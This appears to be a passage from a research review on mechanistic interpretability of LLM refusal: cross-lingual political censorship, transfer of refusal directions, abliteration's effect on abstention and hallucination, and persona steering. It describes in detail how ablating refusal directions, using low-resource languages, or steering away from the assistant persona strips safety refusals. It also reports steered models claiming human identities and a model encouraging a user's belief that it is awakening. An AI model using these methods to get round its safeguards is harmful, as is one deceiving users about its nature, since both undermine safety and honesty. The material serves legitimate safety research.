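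The evidence for any single model is weak. If language made no difference and a model refused three of 32 prompts, 16 in each language, all three refusals would be in Chinese about 11% of the time. The combined evidence is more convincing because four models shifted the same way, with 11 refusals in Chinese and none in English. Frank's counts are also slightly inconsistent. His comparison of refusals and slant lists four Chinese refusals each for GLM-Z1 and Phi-4-mini instead of three.

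These results weaken his argument that Microsoft's Phi-4-mini refuses prompts because of their tone, while Chinese models refuse them because of their subject. In this comparison, Phi-4-mini refused no English prompts and the Chinese set contained no neutral questions, so if its refusals came from the Chinese set, the prompts it refused must have been hostile.

### Four ways of answering in Chinese

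Refusal counts leave out most of what changes when the models answer in Chinese. The human rater found government framing in most Chinese answers from Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-7B, and also recorded accuracy, evasion, refusals and factual errors. An answer can fall into more than one of these categories, for example by repeating the government's account and getting a date wrong.

| Model | Accurate | Government framing | Evasive | Refused | Factual errors |
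|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| GLM-4 | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

Frank describes the four models as using distinct strategies. Qwen2.5-7B almost always repeated the government's position, and DeepSeek-R1-7B usually did too, but with more errors. GLM-4 answered accurately or refused, and Phi-4-mini mostly evaded the question.

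The first two strategies seem to be the same one. DeepSeek-R1-7B began as a Qwen2.5 model, so the similar answers may come from their shared pretraining. Models from the same developer can also differ in strategy. Zhipu made both GLM-4 and GLM-Z1, but GLM-Z1's Chinese answers were far more slanted.

The rater coded 32 replies per model, but these came from only 16 questions. Half the replies came from the unedited models and half from models in which Frank had ablated an unrelated direction as a control. Across the models, 29 of 64 replies in each half had government framing, so the control replies add little information about how the models answer. Frank reports no test of the political direction on the Chinese questions.

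The human rater found no refusals from Phi-4-mini or DeepSeek-R1-7B, although the automatic count had recorded some from both. A second rater agreed with the first on every refusal. These two models therefore probably went from answering in English to evading in Chinese, with some of the evasions miscounted as refusals. The raters agreed much less about what counts as evasion, with a kappa of 0.40 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so the 59% for Phi-4-mini is a rough figure.

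Liu and colleagues found the same move toward evasion in the four commercial Chinese models they tested. In their experiment, asking for help with organizing people rather than expressing an opinion raised refusals by about the same amount in both languages, 27.1 percentage points in English and 29.2 in Chinese. But the gap in refusals between requests about China and identical requests about foreign democracies was 62 points in English and about 20 in Chinese.

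Evasion explains part of that drop. When Liu and colleagues counted evasive answers as failures to help, the gap between China and foreign democracies widened, but it remained smaller in Chinese than in English. A request written in Chinese may also suggest a user in China, which could make a model cautious about organizing a petition in Atlanta as well as in Shanghai. If so, models should refuse requests about foreign democracies more often in Chinese than in English, which could be tested with separate Chinese-language refusal rates for the two settings. The Chinese coding is still preliminary, so the size of the drop may change.

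### Language compared with developer

Pan and Xu found that every model refused more in Chinese, but the language of the question mattered much less than whether the developer was Chinese or American. Frank's models also shifted toward refusing in Chinese, and Phi-4-mini, the only American model he compared, shifted as much as GLM-4. This is compatible with language having a modest effect on models from all developers.

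For refusals, Pan and Xu's result deserves more weight than Frank's, because they asked 145 questions and Frank asked 16 in Chinese. To avoid favoring one language, they had GPT-4o translate the English replies into Chinese before checking them against a list of Chinese refusal phrases. Reviewers checked 5% of the translations and found them accurate. The list misses evasive replies, which Liu and colleagues found mainly in Chinese, so the effect of language is probably larger than the difference in refusal rates.

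*R1dacted* tested DeepSeek's full-size R1 in several languages on 10,030 prompts that the model had censored in English. R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. Switching from English to Chinese therefore made almost no difference for these prompts, but censorship was weaker in languages that a Chinese company has less reason to police. Because of how the prompts were chosen, the English rate is 100% by construction, and the results don't cover questions that R1 censors only in Chinese.

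Noels et al. asked their 14 models about political figures and found a clear home-language effect only in two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat. Both refused most often in Russian, which suggests that their developers tailored moderation to a domestic audience. Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. Some replies counted as refusals were not censorship, because the model only said that it did not know the person.

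Slant depends on language more consistently than refusal does. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) compared the positions that models took on tensions between the United States and China when asked in English and in Mandarin. All 11 models, including the American ones, were more favorable to China in Mandarin, by an average of 0.84 points on the study's scale. The same test in Portuguese, run to check whether any language other than English would have this effect, found an average shift of only 0.12 points, which appeared in eight of the 11 models.

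They conclude that the shift comes mostly from the Chinese-language text in the models' training data. This is plausible, because an American company has no obvious reason to train its model to favor Beijing when a user writes in Chinese. If they are right, some of the slant in Chinese answers was not added in post-training, and ablating a direction that controls refusal may not remove it.

### One harm refusal direction for many languages

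The second question is whether an edit made in one language carries over to another. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this for refusal of harmful requests, but not for political censorship.

They used Google Translate to translate English sets of harmful and harmless instructions into 13 other languages (German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba). For each language, they estimated a refusal direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They first discarded harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse, so the directions should reflect refusal and not just harmfulness. They tested each edit on 572 harmful requests per language, translated the replies into English and used the safety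 classifier WildGuard to assess whether the model had complied.

Unedited models refuse less reliably in some languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 11.9% in Chinese, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues call a language "safety-aligned" for a model if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it. Yoruba, a West African language with little text for training, did not meet this definition.

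Ablating the refusal direction estimated in English greatly increased compliance in the other languages, in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. To test whether refusal depends on English, Wang and colleagues also ablated directions estimated in Chinese, German and Thai in three of the models. Each one raised compliance to about 90% or more in all the safety-aligned languages. Adding a direction lowered compliance. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the English direction cut compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

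They attribute the transfer to the directions being nearly parallel. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction from one language had consistently high cosine similarity with the differences in means from the other languages, at the layer where they extracted it.

### Why refusals fail in some languages

A request refused in English can succeed in another language even if the languages share a refusal direction. Wang and colleagues explain this by how far apart the activations for harmful and harmless prompts lie along that direction. In English, the prompts form two well-separated groups. In many other languages the groups are closer together, and the harmful requests that a model answers lie between them.

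In a simple case, a model refuses whenever an activation's component along the shared direction exceeds 4. Harmful requests in English have components of about 6, and harmless ones about 0. In another language, harmful requests have weaker components, from 2 to 5, so the model answers many of them. A difference in means still gives the same direction in both languages, and ablating it stops the remaining refusals.

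To measure the separation, they used the silhouette score. For each prompt, a is its average distance to the other prompts in its own group and b is its average distance to the prompts in the other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is near 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. A prompt with a = 3 and b = 4 scores 0.25. In Llama 3.1 8B the average was 0.50 for English, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.22 for German.

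The scores only partly support the explanation. Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, although the same model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. That may be so, but it means the silhouette score does not predict which languages are vulnerable.

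Changing the activations directly gives better evidence. The researchers took the average activation on harmful requests that the model answered and subtracted the average on those it refused. Adding this difference to the activations on refused requests made the model answer 20% to 70% of them. Subtracting it from the activations on answered requests made the model refuse nearly all of them. A request's position along this direction therefore influences whether the model refuses it.

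### Where the transfer breaks down

Yoruba was the only language in the set with very few resources for training and testing models. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik, and repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model complied with, before any edit and after ablating the direction estimated in each language.

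| Language of the request | Unedited | English direction | Belarusian direction | Bashkir direction | Tajik direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | 93.2% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 43.9% | 71.9% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 89.5% | 72.2% | 88.6% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 84.6% | 92.0% |

The directions from English and Belarusian worked in nearly every case. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English, and the Tajik direction had a limited one. The high figures in the last two rows are misleading, because the unedited model already complied with most requests in those languages. Ivanova therefore calculates how much of the remaining room each edit used up:

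Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

Here c is the share of requests the model complied with. The Tajik direction has a Δ of 0 on Tajik requests. The Bashkir direction has a Δ of −1.30 on Bashkir requests, which means ablating it made the model refuse more.

Ivanova concludes that directions from the two languages with the weakest safety training fail to control refusal reliably in any language. But in her experiments, the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9% (Δ = 0.63), so it contains some of the refusal signal, though much less than the English one.

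A natural explanation is that a refusal direction is hard to estimate well in a language in which the model rarely refuses. Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the model can refuse in these languages. Without that addition, its response to harmful requests seems too weak to make it refuse often.

The angles did not reliably predict these effects. At the layer where Ivanova took the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine of −0.01, yet ablating the Bashkir direction raised compliance in Belarusian by 19 points. The Bashkir signal aligned best with the English one at later layers, and the Tajik signal did so at earlier layers, so a comparison at a single layer can miss a relationship that exists at others.

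The study covers one model, and its machine translations are a weak point. Ivanova checked them using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least confident about the Bashkir ones. A poor translation could make a harmful request hard for the model to recognize, which would both raise compliance and make the direction less distinct.

### The missing experiment on political censorship

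As of October 2026, no published study appears to have estimated a political direction in English and tested it in Chinese, or the reverse. The harm refusal results don't settle whether this would work, because developers want a model to refuse dangerous requests in every language, while GLM-Z1's behavior suggests that political censorship can be stronger in Chinese. GLM-Z1 also had no English refusals from which to estimate a political direction.

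The closest evidence is from Ko's abliterated Qwen, which stopped refusing questions about 1989 in both languages but kept some of its slant in simplified Chinese. The edit targeted refusal in general, so the result is little evidence about editing a political direction.

A direct test would need a model that refuses political questions in both English and Chinese, such as Qwen3-8B, and one that refuses them only in Chinese, such as GLM-Z1. Researchers would write the same questions in both languages and estimate one direction from each version. Each contrast set would have to be in one language, because comparing Chinese political questions with English neutral ones would produce a direction that partly represents the Chinese language. They would then ablate each direction at a strength of 1 and measure refusals in both languages, on topics they had not used to estimate it.

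For GLM-Z1, researchers would have to estimate the English direction by contrasting political questions with neutral ones. They could test the Chinese direction in English only by adding it to the model's activations, because there would be no English refusals to remove.

| Hypothesis | English direction, tested in Chinese | Chinese direction, tested in English |
|---|---|---|
| Both languages share one direction | Removes about as many refusals as the Chinese direction | Removes about as many refusals as the English direction |
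| Both share a direction, but the signal is weaker in English | Removes most refusals | Adding a little makes the model refuse political questions but not neutral ones |
| Each language has its own direction | Removes few refusals | Removes few refusals, and adding a little does not single out political questions |

The middle hypothesis parallels what Wang and colleagues found for harm refusal, with Chinese as the language where the signal is strong. If political questions in English fell just short of the refusal threshold, the model would refuse only in Chinese even though it uses the same direction in both languages. Adding a small amount of that direction in English would then push political questions over the threshold and leave neutral ones below it.

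The experiment would also have to measure harm refusals before and after each edit. Editing most of the political refusal directions that García-Ferrero and colleagues estimated also weakened harm refusal. Harm refusal directions transfer between languages, so a political direction that contains general refusal could transfer just because of that general component. If harm refusals fell as much as political ones, the result would only repeat the known finding about harm refusal.

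If the shift in Mandarin answers comes from training text, those answers could stay more favorable to the government after editing removes the refusals. Checking the answers in both languages against the same list of facts would show how much of any remaining slant depends on the language.

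## Directions for admitting ignorance and the cost of removing them

A politically censored model often refuses questions it could answer correctly. A model may also refuse because it has no answer, and it can use almost the same apology and statement that it cannot provide the information. Post-training teaches models to abstain to keep them from stating falsehoods, so removing abstention may produce more false answers rather than more correct ones.

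Developers deliberately train models to abstain when they don't know an answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) note in *Do I Know This Entity?* that Google reported improved factual accuracy in Gemma 2 from training data that encouraged refusals. Meta documented similar training for Llama 3.1. In the tests reported in *Abstain-R1* (2026), larger models and stronger reasoners were not consistently better at handling unanswerable questions, and a model trained specifically on such questions did best.

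Ordinary training may discourage models from admitting ignorance. The usual reward for short factual questions is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1 for guessing and 0 for admitting ignorance, so it learns to guess. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) changes the reward to 1 for a correct answer or an explicit statement of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. A Qwen3-8B model trained this way still attempted 44.8% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, although the new rule alone would favor declining every question the model is unsure of.

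Two models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how often they make things up. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asks models about people, places and other entities and checks the replies against descriptions of them. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a matching reply 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of its replies and Gemma in 58.7%. The rest were abstentions, about 31% for Llama and 2.5% for Gemma. GPT-5 mini declined 49.7% of the same questions, and *KGHaluBench* warns that a model this cautious is much less useful.

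### Recognizing a name

Ferrando and colleagues studied how a model detects that it lacks information about something. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the online database Wikidata and had two Gemma 2 models complete sentences about them. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

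They then examined the activation at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, the single-model counterpart of Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder, whose features also correspond to directions. For every feature, Ferrando and colleagues calculated a separation score:

s = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85, the difference between the two rates. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown names. To find features that generalized, they ranked each by its lowest score across the four entity types, so a feature that worked only for songs would rank low.

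The best features, in the middle layers, responded almost exclusively to either known or unknown entities. One known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and an unknown-entity feature was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men". On the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity features were more active and the known-entity features less active, so the features respond to more than whether a name is made up or misspelled.

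The researchers found the features in the pretrained-only models and then tested them in the chat versions, using 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline nearly every question. Editing the weights to remove that direction greatly reduced abstention, while adding the known-entity direction reduced it slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

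The weight edit is better evidence than the additions, because the added vectors were about twice as long as the activations. Since the direction existed before post-training, chat training seems to have connected an existing signal for unfamiliar names to declining to answer. Arditi and colleagues similarly found that the direction for refusing harmful requests predates post-training.

The unknown-entity feature also affects how the model recalls facts. Some attention heads in later layers retrieve facts about a named entity, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction to a known name reduced that attention. If the feature became active on a known name, it could therefore make the model decline to answer and make the facts harder to retrieve.

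*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers, also at Anthropic, built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features, traced which features influenced which, and tested the result by changing features in the original. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) summarize the findings on unfamiliar names. A default "can't answer" circuit pushes the model to decline, and features for known entities suppress it. When the suppression misfires, the model hallucinates. Lindsey and colleagues could induce both refusals and hallucinations by changing these features.

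An example with invented numbers illustrates the misfire. Suppose the "can't answer" signal starts at 5, recognizing a name subtracts from it, and the model declines whenever the result is above 0. A made-up name subtracts 0, so the signal stays at 5 and the model declines. A famous name subtracts 8, so the signal falls to −3 and the model answers. A name that the model has often seen but has learned little about might subtract 6. The signal then falls to −1, and the model answers even though it lacks the facts.

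The accounts differ on what triggers abstention. Claude declines to answer by default, unless recognition stops it from declining. In Gemma, removing a signal for unfamiliarity reduced abstention, so that signal must help cause it. A model could use both mechanisms. The Claude result shows only that its mechanism can occur, because Lindsey and colleagues published successful cases and estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

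### What an abstention direction captures

A direction estimated from abstentions may track something other than a lack of knowledge. In Qwen3-1.7B, nearly all abstentions open with a phrase about the model's knowledge cutoff. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish abstentions from wrong answers in that model and found that the probe's direction largely reflected the opening phrase the model was about to write. A second direction, computed as the difference in means, also reflected the question's subject and how recent the events were.

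Itai and colleagues tried to exclude such differences by writing matched questions. They paired "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" with the same question about an invented novel, changing only the title. They made similar pairs for ambiguous questions and harmful requests, estimated a direction for each of the three kinds from 64 pairs, and steered Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B along them. In every case, the directions from matched pairs changed the models' behavior more than directions from unmatched datasets did. Random directions had no systematic effect.

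The missing-knowledge direction comes from matched pairs that contrast invented entities with real ones, so it may represent unfamiliar names rather than missing knowledge. A model can recognize Jane Austen and still not know what she paid for her writing desk. Sorting examples by how the model responded would address this ambiguity. *Dr. No* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, selects features by comparing unanswerable questions that the model correctly declined with answerable ones that it got right.

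### Does ablating harm refusal reduce abstention?

Abliteration targets refusals of harmful requests, but many users may also be removing some of the model's tendency to admit ignorance without realizing it. Three studies are relevant, each with a different gap.

After ablating the harm direction, Joad and colleagues still found refusal rates of 0.3 to 0.5 on non-safety requests, which is evidence that such refusals partly survive. However, none of their categories isolates missing knowledge. The drop may also have been small. Their main test set was designed so that an unedited model refuses half of the prompts it should refuse, and if the category tests had the same design, the edit lowered the rate by at most 0.2.

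Itai and colleagues did isolate missing knowledge, but they used activation steering instead of ablation. Subtracting the harm direction in Qwen3-4B changed how often the model declined both harmful requests and questions about invented entities. In one example, they asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. The unedited model reasoned that it did not recall such a character. After the researchers subtracted the harm direction, the model named an invented actress, wrote in its reasoning that it would verify this, and then only repeated the name.

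They also found the reverse effect. Steering along the missing-knowledge direction changed refusals of harmful requests, so they warn that an edit meant to reduce excessive abstention could weaken a model's safety training. The direction for ambiguous questions affected abstention on invented entities but barely changed refusals of harmful requests.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, measured the angle between the two directions more carefully, but they tested only adding the directions, not removing them. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts with the same subject and similar wording. In each set, one prompt asked about something nonexistent, one made a sensitive request, and the other two were answerable versions of these. They computed the directions as differences in mean activations in chat versions of Llama 3,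 Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, and in copies of each they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

At the layer where the two directions were closest, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models. But Itai and colleagues report 0.19 for the most effective missing-knowledge and harm directions in Qwen3-4B. Ablating the harm direction also removes a share of any movement along the knowledge direction, equal to the square of the cosine. That share is about 56% at a cosine of 0.75 and about 4% at 0.19.

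The choice of prompts probably explains much of the gap between the studies. Son and colleagues kept only the sets in which all six models declined both the unanswerable and the sensitive prompt and answered the other two, so both of their directions contain whatever makes a model decline. Political and harm directions would look alike for the same reason if researchers estimated both from refused prompts. Itai and colleagues sorted questions by type, whether or not the model declined them. Son and colleagues' unanswerable questions, such as a request for a fictional person's phone number, also resemble sensitive ones. A model may decline some of them to protect privacy, which would make the two directions more similar.

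Son and colleagues also define a shared axis, the line halfway between the two directions, and report that each direction's projection onto it is 0.92 to 0.95. These values follow from the cosine between the directions, so they are not further evidence. Even two perpendicular directions would have projections of 0.71 onto the axis.

Their probes suggest that the overlap is asymmetric. A probe trained to separate sensitive prompts from their answerable versions also separated unanswerable prompts from their answerable versions, with an accuracy of 81% to 86%. A probe trained on the unanswerable prompts and their answerable versions reached only 58% to 63% on the sensitive ones, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that harm refusal depends more heavily on a shared decision to decline, while abstention also involves assessing whether the question is answerable. The signals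 that distinguish the two kinds of refusal became clear only in the final layers, where the knowledge direction favored words such as "presently" and the safety direction favored "illegal" and "privacy".

Together, the three studies make it likely that ablating the harm direction weakens abstention without eliminating it. The size of the effect is uncertain because Joad and colleagues did not test missing knowledge and the other two studies did not use ablation. A direct test would ablate each direction in turn and measure both behaviors. Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One?* (2026) set up this kind of test in Llama 3.1 8B, estimating both directions by difference in means and comparing them at every layer. The result in one model may not carry over to others, because the cosine in Son and colleagues' unmodified models ranges from 0.71 in Gemma to 0.79 in Llama.

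### What a model says when it stops abstaining

Ferrando and colleagues came close to answering whether ablating an abstention direction reveals knowledge the model was withholding. After the edit, Gemma 2 2B answered many more questions about entities they had classed as unknown because it got every tested fact about them wrong. They counted refusals and did not score the answers, but most of the new answers must have been false. When they instead added the known-entity direction, the model invented details about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player.

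The overall effect depends on how many of a model's abstentions were mistakes. In an example with invented numbers, a model is asked 100 questions and has learned the answers to 60. Before the edit, it declines 30 of the 40 unknown questions and, because it is too cautious, five of the known ones. After the edit, it never declines.

| Result | Known, before | Known, after | Unknown, before | Unknown, after | All, before | All, after |
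|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 54 | 0 | 2 | 50 | 56 |
| False | 5 | 6 | 10 | 38 | 15 | 44 |
| Declined | 5 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 35 | 0 |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 56% because the model gives four correct answers it had been withholding and guesses two more correctly. This would count as an improvement on a benchmark that scores only correct answers. But false answers rise from 15 to 44, almost five more for each additional correct answer. The edit therefore lowers the share of the model's answers that are correct from 77% (50 of 65) to 56%.

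*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* provides a real example, measuring Qwen3-8B before and after abstention training. The model rarely declined to answer at first. After training, it declined 55.2% of the PopQA questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it declined 27.5%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. The table converts these figures into answers per 100 questions, assuming the original model attempted every question.

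| Questions | Correct, before | Correct, after | False, before | False, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 22 | 18 | 78 | 27 |
| GPQA | 49 | 44 | 51 | 28 |

The training removed about four correct answers and about 51 false ones on PopQA, and about five correct and 22 false on GPQA. The original model occasionally declined to answer, so the real reductions are slightly smaller. An edit that exactly reversed the training would restore both the correct and the false answers, and on PopQA about 12 of every 13 restored answers would be false. Ablation might do worse if it also damaged the model, or better if it affected only the mistaken abstentions.

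Removing a model's tendency to abstain can recover knowledge only if the model declines questions it could answer. Itai and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B rarely did this in their tests, so there was little to recover. GPT-5 mini declined half the questions in *KGHaluBench*, so it may have more to recover, but the benchmark figures do not show how many of those questions it could have answered.

### Telling a withheld answer from a missing one

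Censorship differs because the model can often answer the questions it refuses. Suppose the 35 refusals in the invented example were responses to political questions, and the model had learned the answers to 30 of those questions. Removing the refusals would raise correct answers from 50 to 80 and false ones only from 15 to 20. Honesty training by Casademunt and colleagues drew out facts that a Qwen model had withheld, which is evidence that real models can resemble this case.

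A falling refusal rate doesn't distinguish the two cases. Confabulation after an edit doesn't either, because the edit may have caused it, as possibly happened in Frank's Qwen3-8B.

One way to tell the cases apart is to measure what the model knows before editing it, in a format that doesn't let it decline. Ferrando and colleagues used unfinished sentences, and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* scored its models once with abstention allowed and once with an answer required. If a model declines a question but answers it correctly when required to, it was withholding the answer. A wrong forced answer is harder to interpret for political questions, because the model may repeat the government's account even if it has learned the facts. Casademunt and colleagues' list of facts, combined with several ways of eliciting them, is a better test for these questions.

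Internal signals could help with questions that have no answer key. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a feature that predicts whether a chat model's answer will be wrong, using only questions the model did not decline. The best one, in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, was most active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its AUROC was 0.73, meaning it would rank a random wrong answer above a random correct one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. That is too weak to judge individual answers. Itai and colleagues also describe Internal Confidence, a 2026 method that uses a model's internal representations to estimate, before it answers, whether a question is within its knowledge, with no extra training.

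Entity features could also help test whether a refusal is censorship. If a model refuses a question about the Tiananmen protests while its known-entity features are active, ignorance is an unlikely reason. If its unknown-entity features are active on the name of an obscure dissident, the model may not know the answer, and ablation would probably produce an invented biography. Ferrando and colleagues tested players, films, cities and songs, so someone would first have to check that the features work on political events and people. Even then, the features would show only that the model recognizes a name, and the half-familiar names that cause errors in Claude's "can't answer" circuit would cause errors in this test too.

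## AI self-identification and the assistant persona

Post-training teaches chat models a fairly fixed way of answering questions about themselves. A typical chat model says that it is an AI, declines to claim emotions or a personal history, resists roles that would have it claim otherwise, and keeps a helpful, even tone. Researchers can check a model's answers about Tiananmen against established facts, but they have no such facts for checking its answers about whether it has feelings.

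Developers train some persona behaviors as refusals. Rager and colleagues tested their crawler on the refused topics in Tulu 3's training data, which include requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking it to share a dream. A refusal direction could plausibly control these replies. An assistant's tone involves no refusal, so it may depend on something else.

Unedited models are also inconsistent about what they are. *RealityTest* (2026) tested whether 17 text models and six speech models disclosed their identity when asked, and found that the probability of disclosure ranged from 8% to 92% among the text models. The wording of the question explained more of the variation (26%) than the choice of model did (18%). *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) found that models told to act as professionals disclosed less reliably, and that explicit permission to disclose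 reversed only part of this decline.

Claims about experience depend on wording too. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), prompts that directed a model's attention to its own processing without mentioning consciousness often produced claims of experience, while prompts that mentioned consciousness tended to produce a trained disclaimer. The same model can therefore give both answers without any edit, so a test of an edit that uses only one question may give a result that doesn't hold for other wordings.

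### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. As Lambert describes the method, an automated pipeline takes a written description of a trait and produces replies that show the trait and replies that do not. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets. Steering against the vector suppresses the trait. Researchers can also track how far a model's activations extend along the vector, for example to notice when further training has changed the model's character.

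Chen and colleagues studied traits including sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. In principle, their pipeline could also produce a vector from the description "identifies itself as an AI." That vector would probably also capture differences in tone, subject and vocabulary between replies from a self-described AI and replies from a self-described person.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the default assistant with many other characters instead of describing a trait, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

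The researchers listed 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Combining these with 240 questions gave 1,200 replies per role. A language model judged whether each reply fully played the role, partly played it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations separately over the fully played and partly played replies. They also averaged the activations over replies that the model being studied gave as itself.

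They used principal component analysis to find the axes along which the role vectors varied most. The first axis was nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end and characters such as bards and ghosts at the other. The default assistant was 3% of the way in from the nearer end of this axis, compared with at least 27% on each of the next nine.

The Assistant Axis is a difference in means based on this finding:

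a = mean(h over the model's replies as itself) − mean(h over fully played roles)

It had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first line at the middle layer of each model. Traits such as "grounded" and "transparent" aligned with the assistant end, while "enigmatic" and "subversive" aligned with the opposite end.

The axis existed in some form before post-training. When Lu and colleagues steered pretrained-only versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B toward the assistant end, the models completed sentences about their job by describing therapists and consultants, and mentioned religious purposes less often. The researchers conclude that the axis mainly reflects helpful human characters from pretraining and became associated with AI later. It therefore combines professional manner, calm, harmlessness and, after post-training, AI identity, rather than representing AI identity alone.

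Lu and colleagues' data could be used to find a narrower direction for AI self-identification. Their fully played and partly played replies for the same role differ in whether the model still identifies as an AI. Subtracting the average activations of one set from those of the other would cancel much of the role's effect and better isolate self-identification.

### Steering away from the assistant

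To test whether the axis controls identity, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, that the models normally played while still identifying as AI. They asked each model questions such as who it was and what it was called, while steering it away from the assistant end of the axis.

When steered, Qwen, Llama and Gemma all took on other identities more often. When told to act as an economist, the unsteered Qwen still said that Alibaba had developed it, while the steered version said that it was born in São Paulo. As a debugger, the steered Qwen claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Llama split about evenly between human and nonhuman identities, while Gemma took on nonhuman ones more often. When steered further, Llama and Gemma began to write in a mystical, theatrical style.

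Steering also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. Lu and colleagues gave the models 1,100 prompts that assigned a persona likely to help with such requests, and between 65.3% and 88.5% of the replies were harmful. Steering toward the assistant lowered that rate significantly, and steering away raised it slightly. Steering along this axis therefore changes a model's safety along with its stated identity and style.

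These results come from activation steering, and ablation might have quite different effects. Suppose the assistant's activations have a component of 30 along the axis and the other characters average 20. Steering by −10 would move the model to that average, while ablation would set the component to 0, far below it. Removing a component restores a neutral state only if neutral activations have a component near zero along that axis.

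### Drift and activation capping

Models also move along the axis without any edit. Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Coding and writing help kept the models near the assistant end. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it. The content of the latest user message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, so a return to practical questions could move the model back toward the assistant end.

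Drift away from the assistant persona made harmful replies possible but did not always lead to them. The position of a model's first reply relative to that persona correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often the model then answered a harmful question. In Qwen, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role gave more harmful answers.

To limit drift, the researchers used activation capping, which sets a minimum for the component along the axis:

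h' = h − min(h·v − τ, 0) v

Here v is the axis and τ is the minimum component along it. With τ = 4, a component of 1 rises to 4, and a component of 6 stays the same. Capping reduced harmful replies to the persona prompts by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with little change on four tests of general ability. The researchers chose the capping settings by comparing results on these same tests, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

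Capping also affected how Qwen talked about itself. In one simulated conversation, a user became convinced that the model was awakening, and the uncapped model encouraged the idea even after the user mentioned worried relatives. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, the model hedged about whether it was conscious and did not endorse the user's theory.

### Harm refusal and claims about minds

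As of October 2026, no published study appears to have estimated a direction for AI self-identification and ablated it. The closest experiments ablate the harm refusal direction and then ask the model about itself.

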